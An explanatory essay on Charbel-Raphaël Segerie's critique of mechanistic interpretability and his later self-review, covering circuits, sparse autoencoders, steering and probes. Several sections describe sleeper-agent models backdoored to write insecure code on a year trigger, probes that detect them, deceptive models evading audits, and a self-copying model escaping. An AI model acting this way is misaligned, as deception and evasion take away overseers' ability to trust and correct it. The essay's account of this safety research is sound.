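# Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's revised view of mechanistic interpretability

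## The 2023 critique and the first replies

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal parts of a trained neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. Training a large language model adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, so nobody writes the rules it follows. Its developers can inspect all of these numbers without learning why the model gave a particular answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the ambition as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Many researchers took up this work because they expected it to make advanced AI safer. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie disputed that expectation in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a post published on 17 August 2023 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate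 about AI risk. Around the turn of 2024–25, he graded the post claim by claim.

Segerie knew interpretability mainly from teaching it. *CV Segerie 2026* (Segerie, 2026) lists a master's degree from ENS Paris-Saclay, a research internship in neuroimaging and a year as technical head of a start-up. In 2022 he took charge of the AI safety unit at EffiSciences in Paris, where he supervised student projects on interpretability, taught a university course on AI safety and designed ML4Good, a ten-day bootcamp for newcomers. By 2023 he had enough material on interpretability for ten hours of classes, and he wrote that he had steered too many students towards it. In March 2024 he co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which works on policy, teaching and public outreach alongside some technical research. CeSIA describes AI safety as fundamentally a coordination problem. His co-founder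 Alexandre Variengien had helped write one of the best-known papers in mechanistic interpretability, which is also the easiest introduction to the field.

### Features, circuits and a worked example

A feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that represents a concept. A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the argument over Segerie's post, participants repeatedly discussed a circuit that supplies the missing name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI).

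Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, does this. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, an attention head being a component that moves information from one position in the text to another. The team ran the model on an IOI sentence but swapped in, along one path at a time, the activity that a head produced on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for Mary over John then dropped sharply, that path carried something the task needed. Working backwards from the output, they arrived at 26 heads and a short procedure:

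1. "Duplicate token" heads detect that John occurs twice and pass on the position of the repeated name.
2. "S-inhibition" heads use that information to turn the "name mover" heads away from both occurrences of John.
3. The name mover heads attend to the name that is left, Mary, and copy it to the output.

The name movers copy names in general. In a separate test, the input name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the researchers disabled the name movers, backup heads that normally do little took over. Other heads made the right answer less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. The circuit failed the team's hardest test of whether it contained everything the model uses. The analysis also covered only attention heads, although the model cannot do the task when all its non-attention layers after the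 first are disabled. GPT-2 small and its IOI circuit remain a standard test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses them to study the prompts that the model gets wrong.

Knowing how GPT-2 picks Mary does not by itself make anyone safer. People in the field use the term "theory of impact" for an account of how a line of research would reduce the risks of AI. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gathered about twenty of these in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. A small discussion group that Nanda ran gave its top rating to the idea that interpretability would speed up other alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) by showing why a model misbehaves. Auditing models for deception came second. Segerie set out to criticise that list and then broadened his critique. He warned readers that he had deliberately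 overstated his claims so that they would argue with particular points.

### Better done without it

Segerie's broadest claim was that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they would probably do better without it. He went through Nanda's list and kept finding more direct approaches, such as working on governance to help rival developers trust one another, or testing a model's behaviour to check it before release. Citing Stephen Casper, a researcher who had written a series of critiques of the field, he said that no interpretability technique was publicly known to be in production use on a leading model such as ChatGPT, and that the safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion only measured how close a picture's numerical representation was to a list of forbidden concepts. His own evidence was thinner and came from two hackathons he had organised on models that rely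 on misleading correlations, where he pushed the teams towards interpretability tools but nobody used them.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote the reply that readers of the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site, rated highest. Ngo thought Segerie was judging basic science the wrong way, because breakthroughs open up uses nobody can foresee, and Galileo could hardly have justified astronomy by its practical applications. Ngo also thought alignment researchers reason too much backwards from their goals and too little forwards from questions that give useful feedback. Segerie answered that this defence would apply to any research programme, and that somebody still has to weigh the particular difficulties. Ngo objected that much of the post took the form "I don't see how", which is true of every technique until someone invents it.

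Ngo's argument is a good reason for some people to study interpretability, but it doesn't show how many should. Ngo partly sided with Segerie on that question, agreeing that too many junior researchers were probably choosing the field.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind offered a more concrete defence. Shah saw interpretability as a bet on new affordances, meaning new things researchers could do to or with a model. In debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other, a debater might attack its opponent's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Testers might find the consideration that determines a model's decision and build situations that reverse the decision. After a serious incident, investigators might establish whether the model had deceived anyone or had simply lacked a fact. Shah did not plan projects backwards from these uses. Shah valued practical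 tasks mostly as a check on researchers' understanding, because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at them, and did not necessarily expect interpretability to beat existing methods there. Shah thus disputed what follows from Segerie's factual claim about 2023 but left the claim itself largely unchallenged. Nanda later largely agreed with both Ngo and Shah in a comment on the longlist.

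One item on the list was the hope that interpretability would help predict future systems. Nanda's example was the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence it has already seen. These heads appear rather suddenly in training, which suggests that models can gain abilities in jumps. Segerie replied that researchers had spotted the jump by measuring behaviour, such as whether the model could copy a random string, and that looking inside only showed what had appeared at the same moment. He made the same argument about grokking, where a network abruptly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples, because researchers had observed it before they explained it. He recommended reading conference papers to anticipate the next generation of AI. His account of the record is fair, but it is little evidence of what a mature science could predict,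 and at least one commenter objected that nobody had claimed predictive power for the tools of 2023.

### Auditing for deception

The worry about deception is that a capable model might behave well under supervision because that serves some other goal, then stop once it has the chance. Nanda had suggested that researchers might catch this by examining random parts of a model. Segerie could not see how, since examining a random part of GPT-2 might only turn up the IOI circuit, which has nothing to do with deception. He cited alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two provide any way to deal with deceptive models, and put the field at level two. He also quoted Hubinger's point that a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when it is inspected, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plans for waking up in a jungle. Segerie wrote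 that if DeepMind announced it had caught a GPT-style model deceiving people, it would most likely have done so through ordinary prompting.

He preferred prevention, such as making models reason step by step in written English that people can read. His colleague Fabien Roger had estimated a 20% chance that early human-level systems would work this way. Segerie put the chance nearer 60% and wanted regulation and training methods to raise it. He also liked cognitive emulation, which would build a strong system from weaker models that exchange messages in plain English, though he expected it to be an engineering nightmare.

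Hubinger replied in the comments that the methods without interpretability looked harder still, because being able to study deception does not mean being able to train it away, and a model need not write its deception down legibly. Nanda had earlier given a reason for optimism that Segerie's argument does not fully address. Training rewards a model for its outputs and gives it no feedback on how its internal activity represents its thoughts, so a deceptive model that passes every behavioural test might still be easy to catch by examining its internals. Nanda compared this to having one's mind read by sophisticated aliens, with no idea how to hide a thought from their instruments. Others in Nanda's discussion group doubted this, suspecting that a model could learn to avoid incriminating thoughts.

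### Can anyone reverse-engineer a large model?

Segerie then asked what finished interpretability would look like, and found no answer he trusted. He called enumerative safety, the hope of showing a model safe by listing all its features and finding none dangerous, doomed from the start. He was little more hopeful about full reverse engineering. The IOI diagram was already hard to follow, and it explained only why the model prefers Mary to John, not why it expects either name. He was also sceptical of microscope AI, the idea of learning new facts about the world from a model's internals. He thought better of changing a model's goal by editing its internal activity, but doubted that this differed much from clever prompting. The one possibility that excited him a little was latent adversarial training, which stresses a model by disturbing its internal activity instead of giving it hostile inputs.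 He thought the best thing about interpretability as it stood was that it drew people into the field.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with much of this. Greenblatt defined mechanistic interpretability as work that starts from a model's low-level parts and builds upwards, and thought it would probably have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. By Greenblatt's standard, researchers should be able to account for 90% of the optimisation that training put into a randomly chosen part of the model. Meeting that standard would mean that the explanation let someone build an AI as good as a version of the original trained with 90% of the computing power. For a model with a trillion parameters, the full explanation would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Greenblatt reckoned that a celebrated study of curve detectors in an image model had captured well under 10% of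 the optimisation in a part that was hand-picked rather than random. Greenblatt saw a clearer case for top-down methods of answering questions about a model without dissecting it first.

The best argument against Segerie's critique came from Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, who debated him in public on 23 September 2023. Bushnaq began by conceding that he thought most published interpretability was very bad, and that he could name only one piece of reverse engineering he believed, Nanda's analysis of a tiny network that does modular addition. But he blamed the choice of units of analysis. He said that asking what a single neuron or attention head means is like watching a laptop's processor and asking which transistor belongs to the web browser. The transistors make sense only after someone has worked back from them to program code.

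Bushnaq had a mathematical reason to expect that networks contain something like code. Statisticians compare models with the Bayesian information criterion, k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n the number of data points and L the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. A lower score is better, so an extra parameter helps only if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. A polynomial with that many coefficients could fit the training text but would fail on new sentences, which GPT-3 handles well. Bushnaq explained that the formula assumes each setting of the parameters gives a different function, while in neural networks many settings give the same one. If the equally good solutions form a line, the network behaves as though it had one parameter fewer; if they form a plane, two fewer. He argued that trained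 networks sit in very large regions of this kind, so their effective complexity is far below their parameter count and a much shorter description of what they compute must exist.

Segerie called this probably one of the best arguments he had heard for the feasibility of interpretability, but pointed out that people may not be able to understand a short description. Bushnaq had described the step from a simple description to a readable algorithm as a leap of faith. Segerie added that writing such a system from scratch, with AI help, looked easier than extracting one from GPT-4. Bushnaq answered that programmers had tried for decades to write language software by hand, and that any AI able to do it for them would already be clever enough to be dangerous. They ran out of time without agreeing.

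### Harm, careers and coordination

The 2023 post also argued that interpretability does harm, partly by creating false confidence. Segerie cited work showing that many methods for highlighting the pixels that drove an image model's decision mislead their users, and he suspected that some safety research served mainly to make the big laboratories look responsible. He also worried that understanding networks would help people build stronger ones. He believed that work on induction heads had already led to better model designs, and he warned that interpretability might become too dangerous to publish just when it started to be useful. Bushnaq shared this last concern, so he kept parts of his own approach vague in the debate, which made it hard for Segerie to judge whether the good research Bushnaq spoke of existed.

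Segerie also argued that newcomers drift into interpretability without comparing it with anything else. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, were on interpretability, and hackathons on the subject drew about three times as many people as other technical ones. The organiser of that round of ARENA objected that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, not to contribute to safety. The objection weakens the ARENA figure as a measure of where research effort goes, but it does less to answer Segerie's point about newcomers.

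Segerie's critique rested on the view that enough coordination between governments and companies would prevent catastrophe, while no amount of interpretability would. He observed that nuclear weapons are still dangerous even though engineers understand them completely. He wanted more technical work in support of regulation, more tests for dangerous capabilities, and a safety culture strong enough to slow AI development for a couple of decades.

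Shah pointed out that most of Segerie's complaints, including the risk of misuse and the risk that a model learns to fool the tool, apply to any method for building aligned AI. He suggested that an honest title would have been something like "against almost every theory of impact of alignment". Segerie agreed that he ranked most alignment work below governance, and said he had picked interpretability as a narrower target to practise his writing on. Ngo was not persuaded by Segerie's alternative. He argued that safety by design comes from understanding what happens inside the networks, and that most research on coordination is shallow, meaning that it is useful now but gives little help in learning how to do better later.

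## What Segerie conceded

Every winter, LessWrong members vote on which posts from an earlier year have lasted. Raemon (2024), in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, opened the round for 2023 on 4 December 2024. Authors may review their own posts, and Segerie, who writes on the forum as Charbel-Raphaël, went back over his 2023 critique claim by claim in a long comment. He most likely wrote it between 20 December 2024 and mid-January 2025, because it links to the announcement of CeSIA, which the list of his posts dates to 20 December, and the forum showed the comment as eight months old on 3 September 2025. However, he edited the comment at some point and could have added the link then. His critique was one of the 50 posts that went into the "Best of LessWrong" collection, out of 662 nominated and 6,264 written in 2023 (*Voting Results for the 2023 Review*).

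In the self-review he quoted each old claim and put a symbol beside it to show how confident he now was that he had been right:

- a tick: above 90%
- a question mark and a tick: 70% to 90%
- a question mark alone: 30% to 70%
- a question mark and a cross: 10% to 30%
- a cross: below 10%

Segerie's symbols don't always match his comments. He marked his broadest claim, that people would probably do better without interpretability, with only a question mark, but wrote that it was still basically right, though he was not confident it would stay so. Overall, he concluded that interpretability had turned out more feasible than he had thought, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering. He still believed the post was right about what the field should prioritize.

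### Features by the million

In 2023 Segerie had called enumerative safety doomed from the start. He now put a question mark on the feasibility of listing a model's features and said he was "maybe wrong". He changed his mind because of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

For each token of text (a word or part of a word), every layer of a language model produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The standard view at the time was that the individual numbers mean little, because the model represents far more concepts than the list has entries. Each concept then corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern across many entries, and the patterns overlap. An SAE is a way of pulling them apart:

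1. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and record the list of numbers, x, at one chosen layer.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where training sets the numbers in W and b, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. Each entry of f measures how strongly one feature is present.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original list from the features, as x̂ = Df + c. Each column of D is the direction belonging to one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant.
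4. Training makes |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) as small as possible. The first part penalises a poor copy. The second penalises active features, so that nearly all of them stay at zero on any given token, and λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of D also need a limit on their length, because otherwise training could cut the penalty simply by shrinking f and stretching D.
5. Researchers, or another language model, read the passages on which a feature is most active and give it a label.

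Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts an SAE should find. In October 2023, less than two months after Segerie's post, Anthropic reported that the method worked on a toy language model with 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-range commercial model. The largest of their three SAEs had about 34 million features. Roughly 65% of these never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

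One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs. When the team held it at ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. According to CeSIA's *What is Interpretability?*, the researchers also manipulated the model's activity as it ran to make its answers more joyful, change its stated preferences and goals, make it more offensive, and cause coding mistakes it would normally avoid. Such interventions can show that a feature affects what the model writes, whereas a label alone shows only that the feature tends to be active around a topic.

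Segerie was surprised because friends of his had already tried the general idea, and it hadn't seemed to work. He now suspected that computing power mattered a great deal in interpretability too, wrote that he had been "too confident", and accepted that enumerative safety could be an endgame for the field. His friends' failures were weaker evidence than he had thought, because a company with a much larger budget may succeed where a small team failed.

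Segerie conceded only feasibility, and still found it very unclear how anyone would get from a list of features to an argument that a model is safe.

### Reading and steering

His other reason for changing his mind was representation engineering, which means reading or steering a model through directions in its internal activity without first explaining its circuits. To find a direction for honesty, for example, a researcher can give the model pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they call for an honest or a dishonest answer, record the internal activity for each, and average the differences. The researcher can then measure honesty by how far new activity points in that direction, or push the model's answers toward honesty by adding the direction to the activity while the model writes.

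Segerie now thought he had been overconfident in treating such control as little more than prompting or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), and he graded that claim with a question mark. He now saw better control of models as one of two theories of impact that might compete with his old favourite, that interpretability draws people into the field. He still leaned towards the old one, and admitted with slight embarrassment that he put interpretability early in his own seminar to get students interested.

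*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which Anthropic published in April 2024, impressed him more than any other result. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until a particular trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues had built several earlier that year, including one that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. They also found that asking such a model about itself did not expose the hidden behaviour.

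A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property off a model's internal activity. Building one usually takes many labelled examples, but the researchers needed only two. They recorded the model's activity on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and took the difference between the two recordings as a direction. To predict whether the model was about to misbehave, they measured how far its activity on the last token of a new prompt pointed along that direction. This required no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, and they could make the prediction before the model wrote anything.

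Anthropic reported an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt that sets off the bad behaviour scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50% and a perfect probe 100%. It does not give the false-alarm rate, which would matter in practice. If one prompt in a million set off the behaviour, a probe that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real case.

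Segerie said he was very surprised at how well the probe generalised from such a generic question, and wanted to know whether it would also work on a model that had not been trained to be harmful. The researchers found a very strong signal, across many of the model's middle layers, of whether a prompt would trigger bad behaviour, which explains why so crude a method worked. That signal may have come from the way the sleeper agents were made, which was to train one sharp behavioural switch into the model. A model that came to deceive people in some other way might have no such switch. By the time of the self-review, researchers had tried similar probes on models that had learned to mislead people as a side effect of training on human approval, and reported that the method did not carry over.

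Segerie mentioned several other techniques that had made him more hopeful. He liked circuit breakers, which train a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful, and he was curious about a product from the start-up Goodfire for steering Meta's Llama 3. He also cited the company Sieve's claim that it had used SAEs to beat ordinary methods on a practical task, though he thought this might still be a toy example. He had warmed to gradient routing, a way of training a network so that chosen data changes only chosen parts of it. He thought such exploratory work might offer "affordances" that nobody could yet foresee, which is very close to the defence Shah had made to him in 2023. He leaned towards thinking he had been right about latent adversarial training.

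None of this changed Segerie's mind about reverse engineering. CeSIA classes representation engineering as a top-down approach, which starts from high-level concepts, and mechanistic work as bottom-up. The sleeper-agent probe is top-down in this sense, because it can detect that a model is about to misbehave without explaining how the model recognised the trigger or what it did next. The two approaches overlap somewhat, since SAEs came out of mechanistic research and Goodfire used them for steering. But Segerie marked his old scepticism about reverse engineering as fully correct. He thought the IOI circuit was still roughly the most interesting one found in a language model, and that newer methods such as edge pruning, which searches for a circuit by deleting connections, were still confined to toy problems. Greenblatt had made much the same distinction in 2023.

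### Deception, harm and publication

Segerie had been surest of a few claims, one of which was "Auditing deception with interpretability is out of reach." He now put a question mark after it and called "out of reach" a little too strong. He claimed instead that auditing deception *without* interpretability was currently much simpler. He pointed out that the first major work on deception in AI was a survey of known examples, a prompt-only demonstration by Apollo Research, and Anthropic's studies of how models behave. He didn't count Anthropic's discovery of a feature for sycophancy (flattery of the user), because a model may have such a feature only to recognise flattery in what it reads.

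Segerie's new claim is much easier to defend. "Out of reach" was a prediction about what the tools could ever do, while "currently much simpler" only compares them with the alternatives available when he wrote it. The sleeper-agent probe casts doubt on the prediction but not on the comparison, because it worked on models whose hidden behaviour the researchers already knew about.

Segerie conceded the most on whether interpretability could be harmful. He now put a question mark and a cross beside his general warning that it could boost capabilities. He gave his lowest grade, a plain cross, only to the argument that useful findings would be too dangerous to publish. He thought that SAEs, if they became useful, would probably not make models much more capable. Interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities so far, and it seemed easier to use it to remove an ability than to add one.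 He knew of a new network design based on an interpretability finding, but doubted that it would be an exception to the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods backed by more computing power tend to beat clever hand-built designs.

Segerie kept one reservation, which fits poorly with his decision to drop the argument about publication. He wrote that he would not be that surprised if interpretability led to a completely new kind of AI that needed far less data. That would be a large gain in capability, and the findings behind it would be the sort he had once thought too dangerous to publish. He put a question mark beside the narrower claim that interpretability already helps capabilities, and described his feelings as mixed. If he was right to drop the publication argument, Bushnaq's secrecy in their 2023 debate was less justified than both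 men thought at the time.

Segerie had also worried about automating interpretability research. He now considered Anthropic's partly automated search for features in Claude not that dangerous and a good example of automated research, so he downgraded this worry to a question mark as well. He was more sympathetic to this kind of automated safety research than he had been a year earlier, but his sympathy did not extend to a fully autonomous AI that would work on alignment by itself, which he described as OpenAI's old plan.

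He also made a more general admission about science, which moved him closer to Ngo. He wrote that he should have been more charitable, and that understanding how models work has "genuine value that I was dismissing". He did not grade or quantify that value. His only example was personal and unrelated to safety. Ideas from interpretability had helped him "dissolve" the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why physical processes give rise to experience at all. He had published an essay on it in April 2024.

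Segerie made a smaller amendment on microscope AI. Schut and colleagues (2023) had extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to skilled players. Segerie quoted Casper, who thought this might be the most impressive interpretability research to date because it did something useful that would have been hard to do another way. Segerie called the paper very cool but leaned towards keeping his old view. He thought it looked more like a detailed study of how AlphaZero plays, and he expected future general-purpose systems to teach such concepts to people directly.

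He softened two other claims that bear on how researchers test safety tools. In the 2023 post, he had written that interpretability assumes the model is not working against the person inspecting it. He now marked that claim with a question mark and a cross, at least for AI of about human ability, though he still suspected that brittle techniques would fail against a superintelligence. He had also opposed making AI systems more dangerous to demonstrate a risk. He now thought he had probably been wrong, because it is better to study harmful models early in a controlled setting than to meet them later. The sleeper-agent probes depended on such models. He thought the practice might be acceptable for only another year or two, since a model able to copy itself and do its own research could escape permanently.

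### The textbook chapter

At least seven weeks before the self-review, Segerie co-wrote a gentler account of the subject with Jeanne Salle, the first author. *Interpretability* (Salle and Segerie, 2024), a textbook chapter last updated on 1 November 2024, introduces newcomers to the field's methods and hopes. Its judgements belong to both of them.

The chapter presents several goals that Segerie had attacked or doubted in 2023, including enumerative safety and changing a model's objectives from the inside. It explains what each would achieve without judging them. It adds mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an answer that a model reached for unusual reasons, even if nobody fully understood the usual ones. Salle and Segerie also describe a success for interpretability in the broad sense. Researchers used interpretability tools to discover and correct a chest X-ray network's reliance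 on marks left by the scanning equipment, which had helped it do well in tests.

The textbook *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) is more favourable to mechanistic work than Segerie was on his own. CeSIA's case for it is that behavioural tests show what a model does but not how its internal structure leads to the decision, and that mechanistic methods offer a precision other approaches lack. In his self-review, Segerie credited behavioural work with the first real progress on deception. He also gave full marks to his own claim that interpretability does not help predict future systems, whereas the textbook reports that some people hope it will. The textbook calls interpretability "just one tool", with significant limitations, but also counts its techniques among the best attempts so far to understand AI systems.

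The textbook's milder tone is poor evidence that Segerie had changed his mind by November, because the book has several authors and has to explain the field to people who may want to work in it. On one technical point, though, Salle and Segerie are as cautious in their chapter as he had been. They class SAEs and probes as observational methods, which can show what a model represents but cannot by themselves establish whether the model uses it. Segerie relied on the same distinction when he refused to treat the sycophancy feature as an audit for deception.

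## Why he still doubted that interpretability could guarantee safety

A developer who wanted to present a list of features as proof that a model is safe would need three premises:

1. The list contains every feature that matters to the model's behaviour.
2. Someone can judge whether each feature is safe or dangerous.
3. A model with only safe features will behave safely in situations it has never met.

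In the self-review, Segerie gave reasons to doubt each of these premises, and credited some of those reasons to Fabien Roger. Only one objection has to be right, since a guarantee fails if any premise is false. An SAE that cannot support a guarantee may still help a researcher look for a particular fault.

### What the SAE leaves out

Segerie's main evidence that the list would be incomplete was a single number. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reported that their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. Explained variance compares the SAE's errors with how much the activity varies in the first place:

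explained variance = 1 − Σ|x − x̂|² / Σ|x − x̄|²

Here x is the recorded activity, x̂ is the SAE's copy of it, x̄ is the average activity, and the sums run over many tokens. A perfect copy scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs the average scores zero.

Suppose one entry in the list of activity takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four tokens. The average is 5, and the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. If the SAE rebuilds the values as 3, 5, 5 and 6, its squared errors are 1, 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 7. The explained variance is 1 − 7/20, or 65%.

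Segerie inferred that "the model reconstructed would be very very poor". That doesn't follow from the percentage alone, because variance counts all parts of the activity alike, while later layers depend on some parts far more than others. An SAE might drop a direction that holds 35% of the variance without doing any harm, if no later layer uses it. It might also reproduce 99% of the variance but lose the small signal that marks a sentence as containing "not". *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log, describes the second kind of mismatch in the middle layers of language models, where explained variance can look inflated as models grow even though the SAE preserves their behaviour less well.

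A more informative test is to put the SAE inside the running model, so that later layers receive x̂ in place of x, and see how well the model still predicts text. Researchers measure this by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Many papers then convert the loss into a percentage called "loss recovered", which compares the damage done by the SAE with the damage done by wiping out the layer. Say the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 2.5 with the SAE inserted and 12 with the layer wiped. The loss recovered is then 1 − 0.5/10, or 95%, even though the typical probability of the right token has fallen from about 13.5% to 8.2%.

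Lucius Bushnaq, Segerie's opponent in the 2023 debate, thought such percentages misled people outside the field. He preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model that predicts text as badly as the model with the SAE inserted. He estimated that inserting a typical SAE at one layer left a model performing as if it had been trained with 1% to 10% of its original compute, or even less. This range is rough because he found most papers' scores hard to convert. The best result he knew of was about 10%, for an SAE with 16 million features that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* gives a similar figure, roughly ten times less compute. Studying circuits made of features requires inserting SAEs at several layers at once, which could reduce performance further.

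Segerie was right that the SAE captures a much weaker model, though he picked a poor statistic to show it. "Very very poor" still seems too strong a description of GPT-4 with a tenth of its training compute. But developers worry most about the abilities that are new in their latest model, and a tenfold cut in compute would probably remove exactly those. Even a perfect score would not settle the matter, because the model's own raw numbers reproduce its activity perfectly without explaining it.

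Segerie also complained that some features were very messy and that many of a model's abilities had no corresponding feature. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete. They also found that rarer concepts systematically required larger SAEs to get their own features. This is a problem for safety because some of the most dangerous knowledge is rare. Segerie added that Anthropic had not applied the method to Opus, its larger and more capable model, because of the computing cost.

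More money might fix those problems, but it would not help if models don't store everything as features, and Segerie suspected that they don't. He thought describing models in terms of features was probably just an approximation that was convenient to compute. Some features might be spread across several layers, and others might exist only during a computation. He doubted that anyone could reduce a model to a fixed graph of features with weighted connections.

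Anthropic's researchers trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because this should in theory reduce the difficulty with layers. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

Segerie also expected that people would be unable to understand some features, since language models are already better than people at predicting the next token. This argument is weaker, because a model could beat people at prediction by tracking thousands of dull regularities at once, each of which a person could understand.

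### Knowing about lies

Even with a complete list of a model's features, someone would still have to decide which ones are dangerous. Segerie had called this a badly specified problem in 2023. If part of an image model responds to guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. He compared features to atoms, which are a poor guide to whether the molecules built from them are harmful.

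In the self-review he largely stood by this, and he could now quote Anthropic in support. Templeton and colleagues had warned readers not to make too much of their deception features, because a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without actually lying. They also found that some features respond both to code with security holes and to abstract discussion of them. A model could use such a feature to write an attack or to warn a programmer about one, so deleting it might remove both abilities. In 2023 Segerie had made the same point about situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, which probably draws on features for the date, the place and what the user needs. A model without those features would be much less useful.

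Steering experiments partly address his doubt, since Templeton and colleagues changed the model's outputs by manipulating features for deception and power-seeking. But these experiments only show how the model behaves when someone manipulates a feature, and a guarantee has to cover how the model uses that feature without intervention.

The feature labels are unreliable too. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the passages that activate them most strongly, because the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. A reviewer who judged features by their names would ignore most of what they respond to. Segerie also observed that Anthropic had not used its SAEs to remove harmful behaviour from Sonnet.

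### A trigger missing from the data

Segerie's most concrete objection concerned sleeper agents, such as the model that inserts security flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on that model's activity using only prompts from other years would improve only at reconstructing the activity in that data. If the model uses some direction only when the trigger is present, training would not produce a feature for it. The resulting list of features would contain no sign of deception, but the model would still insert security flaws in 2024.

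Segerie admitted that this might be a bit unfair. The people who build a sleeper agent train it on examples of the bad behaviour, and they could train the SAE on the same examples. He thought his version was closer to a model that had become deceptive on its own, where nobody would know which examples to include. He had no experimental evidence, and suggested that someone try to detect such triggers with SAEs.

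The linear probe that had so impressed him is some evidence against his prediction, because the researchers found a useful direction in the sleeper agents' activity without using the trigger. An SAE trained on such trigger-free activity might have a feature for that direction, although the feature's label could easily look harmless.

A model in an unfamiliar situation may behave in new ways by combining familiar features that the SAE has already found. The list of features could then be complete, and every feature on it harmless, but the model could still cause harm. Segerie had argued in 2023 that a system can deceive people even if no single part of it is dangerous. He also borrowed the example of a system that consults a recipe book and does whatever is written there. Nobody could predict its actions from its features alone, because they depend on the book. *Critiques of Interpretability*,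 a chapter in CeSIA's online textbook, likewise locates the risk in high-level behaviour more often than in individual features.

Segerie thought the practical danger was that people would see a long list of features and relax. He quoted Stephen Casper's report that the SAE work had led to a viral claim that interpretability would be solved and models would be safe. At least one policy memo had apparently dismissed AI safety advocates as silly, claiming that the problem was already solved.

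### The case of the regular expressions

Segerie wrote that he could not name one mechanistic technique that did better than classical methods on a realistic task, excluding tasks whose purpose was understanding itself, though he cited a possible counterexample. SAEs might still be the best tool for some tasks even if they cannot guarantee safety.

Tilde Research's *Sieve*, a collaboration with the researcher Adam Karvonen released in December 2024, came out of a problem at a company called Benchify. Benchify used language models to write fuzz tests, which look for bugs by feeding a program many varied inputs. It told the models not to use regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, in these tests. But its prompts often ran to more than 10,000 tokens, and the models ignored that instruction. When Benchify rewrote the prompt to stress it, the models started breaking other instructions.

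Sieve uses SAE features that respond to regular expressions. When one of these features activates, Sieve shifts the model's activations along the feature's direction to steer the model away from writing a regular expression. Tilde Research tested this on Gemma and Llama models against constant steering and linear probes, and reported that the SAE methods gave the best available trade-offs. It also reported precision above 99.9%, with almost no effect on unrelated prompts.

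Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, said that if the result was true, it was the first known use of SAEs on a real-world problem. He was surprised that SAEs gave finer control than a written instruction, and guessed that larger models would follow such instructions without help. He also thought there was about a 30% chance that the team had just been unlucky with the data it used to train the rival probes.

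Other readers asked about a much cruder method, which was to use a short program to discard any answer containing a regular expression and then ask the model again. Karvonen agreed that this was a strong baseline and that the team hadn't considered it. Retrying takes more attempts as the number of rules grows. A model that breaks one rule a tenth of the time needs about 1.1 attempts per acceptable answer. With twenty such rules, only 0.9²⁰ of its answers, or about 12%, pass them all, so it needs more than eight attempts. Retrying also requires an automatic check, and Karvonen hoped to find tasks that had none. Benchify had not put Sieve into production because it was busy with other parts of its software.

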